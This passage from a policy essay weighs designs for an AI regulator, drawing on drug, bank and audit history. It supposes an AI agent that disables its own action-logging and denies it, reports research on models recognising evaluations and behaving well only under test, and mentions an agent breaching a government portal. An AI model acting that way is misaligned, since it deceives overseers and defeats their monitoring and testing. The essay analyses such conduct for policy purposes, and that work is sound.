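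Jayapal's plan would prevent some past failures. If the authority doubted a company's evidence, the company would have to wait, as Merrell did with thalidomide. The quarterly certificates would make it harder for executives to claim later that nobody had told them of a danger. But the Federal Reserve had strong powers over Silicon Valley Bank and did not use them in time, and the outline does not specify when inspectors must order a shutdown. The authority would also oversee the companies it had chartered, so its officials might be slow to admit they had been wrong.

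Congress would judge individual companies poorly, because a vote on one company's charter would favor whoever lobbied hardest. Established companies could also use the process to keep rivals out, the kind of capture Stigler described.

Charters would last ten years. A company chartered in 2016, two years before OpenAI released its first GPT model, would not have needed to renew until this year. The separate approval of high-risk systems is therefore the more important safeguard, and it too should expire. Makena's maker kept selling the drug for years while it objected to withdrawal. If an AI model's approval expired automatically unless the company produced new evidence, the company could not keep the model in use merely by objecting.

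### Audits and incident reports

The third design would give the government less to do. Companies would release models when they chose, but the law would require independent audits and prompt reports of serious incidents, as some states already do. The proposed FRONTIER Act would take this approach at the federal level.

Reporting rules mainly address the first of the five steps at which a warning can fail, which is getting the information to the regulator. They would shorten delays like the three months before Australia learned that an OpenAI agent had breached its Medicare portal, if the law required notice to the victim. They would not help if officials misread the reports, as FCA call-handlers did, or lacked the power to act on them, as the FDA often did before 2007.

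Auditors could find problems that a company has missed, but the value of their audits depends heavily on who pays them. Before 2008, the banks that issued mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The official inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. But the agencies had also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall, so the downgrades alone do not show that the payments were to blame.

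Better evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, but Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. A 2012 study by John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's until it also began charging issuers, and then the gap closed. Its ratings rose only for bonds that were expected to bring in higher fees or were of lower quality, where it had the most to gain from being generous.

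An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. The state required polluting factories to have an annual audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly split 473 factories into two groups for two years. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers checked some of the readings by repeating the measurements, and in the second year these auditors earned more for accurate readings.

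Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but 59% actually did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limits. Factories also cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much pollution varies between factories), and the dirtiest made the largest cuts.

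The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment does not show how much each one contributed. But it is strong evidence that auditors respond to incentives, and the same arrangement would suit AI. Developers could pay into a fund, a public body could assign their auditors, and a second team could repeat part of each audit. Repeating a test of an AI model would be harder than measuring smoke a second time, however, because two competent teams might disagree about what to measure.

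### One incident report, two regulators

Suppose a hospital reports that an AI agent, running on a model released three months earlier, switched off the system that recorded its actions and then denied doing so. Nobody was hurt. The hospital may have set the agent up badly, or the model may have a fault that affects every customer. Assume one in five reports like this reveals a real fault. As in the earlier examples, a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 9, so the threshold for a restriction is a 10% chance of a real fault.

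The first regulator has a safety office that played no part in approving the model. Its rules require an independent check after any report of an agent disabling its own monitoring. If the check supports the report, the model may not work unsupervised unless a named official gives written reasons for waiting. The office gets the records directly from the hospital and its cloud provider, and the office's own testers repeat the task. Suppose their test reproduces the behaviour in 90% of cases with a real fault and 10% of cases without one. If the test reproduces the behaviour, the chance of a real fault rises from 20% to 69%, and the restriction begins. If it doesn't, the chance falls to 3%, and the office closes the case.

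The second regulator sends the report to the officials who approved the model. They ask the developer, which blames the hospital's settings. It would probably do this even if the model were at fault, because it may not know about the fault. Suppose developers deny a fault in 90% of cases where there is none and in 60% where there is one. After a denial, the chance of a real fault is still 14%. That is enough to justify a restriction, but these officials would lose 3 by admitting a mistake, so they wait until the chance passes 40%. No rule requires them to look again, and the file stays open.

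| What the regulator learns | Chance of a real fault | Separate office (acts above 10%) | Approving office (acts above 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer denies a fault, and nobody checks | 14% | Restricts | Waits |
| An independent test reproduces the behaviour | 69% | Restricts | Restricts |
| An independent test does not reproduce it | 3% | Closes the case | Closes the case |

Given 100 such reports, 20 of them about real faults, the first regulator would miss two faults and restrict eight sound models, for a total loss of 26. The second, which would act only when the developer did not deny the fault, would miss 12 faults and restrict eight sound models, for a loss of 116. It would do better to restrict every reported model, for a loss of 80.

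Independent verification accounts for most of the benefit in this example, because even reluctant officials tend to act when the evidence is clear. The separate office matters when the evidence stays weak, but without verification it would restrict many sound models. The preset trigger mainly saves time. If the harm from a fault builds up evenly over a year, a regulator that acts after two weeks prevents 96% of it. One that takes seven months, as the Federal Reserve did over its unfinished agreement with Silicon Valley Bank, prevents 42%.

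### Where drugs and banks are poor guides

The worked example assumes that officials know how reliable their tests are. Drug regulators can count deaths in a trial, and bank supervisors can count capital, but AI evaluators have no agreed measure of safety. Nguyen and colleagues add that test results are uncertain in ways nobody reports, and that models become too capable for the tests. They would have a regulator certify how a company monitors its models, rather than one model on one day, and admit that its early judgements are provisional. That would be honest, but the Federal Reserve also judged Silicon Valley Bank partly by its processes. A bank or an AI company can have good procedures and still have a dangerous product.

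Unlike a medicine, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models a mixture of test transcripts and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. A model that behaves well only during tests could pass every check before release. Suppose the model in the hospital example recognises most tests, so the testers reproduce only 30% of real faults. If they find no fault, the chance that there is one is still 16%, and the safety office should restrict the model.

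Car regulation may be a better guide here. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions during normal driving. An AI regulator could similarly study records of ordinary use, but it would need strict rules to protect users' privacy.

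AI models also change faster than drugs. The FDA had more than four years to learn about Vioxx between the VIGOR trial and the drug's withdrawal. By the time a regulator finished an inquiry that long into an AI model, most customers would probably be using a later one. The evidence would still be useful if the later model had the same fault, but officials would have to decide whether it did.

Secrecy is also a bigger problem in AI regulation than in banking. A bank examiner's confidential report could start a run if it became public. A report on how to make a model design a weapon could help someone build one, so outsiders may never be able to check whether the regulator responded properly. Nguyen and colleagues propose setting three levels of disclosure from the beginning: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details for a small group of officials. A regulator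 could also publish the dates of each serious warning and its own response without revealing the warning's contents.

Finally, some AI harms might be impossible to reverse. Merck could take Vioxx off the market, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded copies of it. Very large harms also make the threshold formula less useful. If missing a danger would do 999 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.1%, and a regulator would have to act on almost any rumour. An AI regulator would need to decide in advance which evidence points to harm on that scale, and check for it before release. Drug regulators can reasonably leave more to surveillance after release.

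### The case against a new regulator

Some opponents of a new AI regulator would rely on the courts instead. If developers had to pay for the damage their models did, they would have a reason to find faults before anyone else. Insurers would charge careless companies more, and customers could move to safer competitors. Lawsuits also bring out evidence, such as the clinical trial results for Avandia that GSK posted online under a settlement.

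But liability can come late. Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle Vioxx claims in 2007, three years after withdrawing the drug. Liability also deters too little when the damage could exceed what a company owns. If a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected loss to society is $10 billion, but the most the company can expect to lose is $0.5 billion. Competition can also fail to protect victims, because they may not be customers. The Australian government could not have protected its Medicare portal by choosing a different AI supplier.

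Others prefer private governance because they doubt that officials can keep up. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) argues that frontier AI moves too fast for ordinary federal rule-making. City Journal's *A Roadmap for Sensible AI Regulation* proposes that developers work together on their own rules, and quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor as saying that companies regulate themselves partly to "stave off federal or state intervention". The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a credible threat of government intervention. If AI companies believe the government will never regulate them, they have much less reason to be strict with one another.

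Opponents' best argument is that a regulator would sometimes restrict AI models over false alarms. In June 2026, Commerce Department restrictions led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and Anthropic and OpenAI both called the government's demands that summer excessive. If the companies were right, their customers lost useful tools for little benefit. A permanent regulator with a low threshold for intervening could cause such losses often, and some would be hard to see, such as a medical discovery delayed by a year.

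A regulator could reduce the harm from false alarms by making its first restrictions narrow and temporary. In the hospital case, it could impose a 30-day ban on unsupervised use of the model, which would leave other uses available and expire unless officials published new evidence. If this halved the harm from a false alarm but prevented just as much damage from a real fault, the threshold for acting would fall from 10% to about 5%. The regulator could then act earlier than the Commerce Department did and still do less harm when it was wrong.
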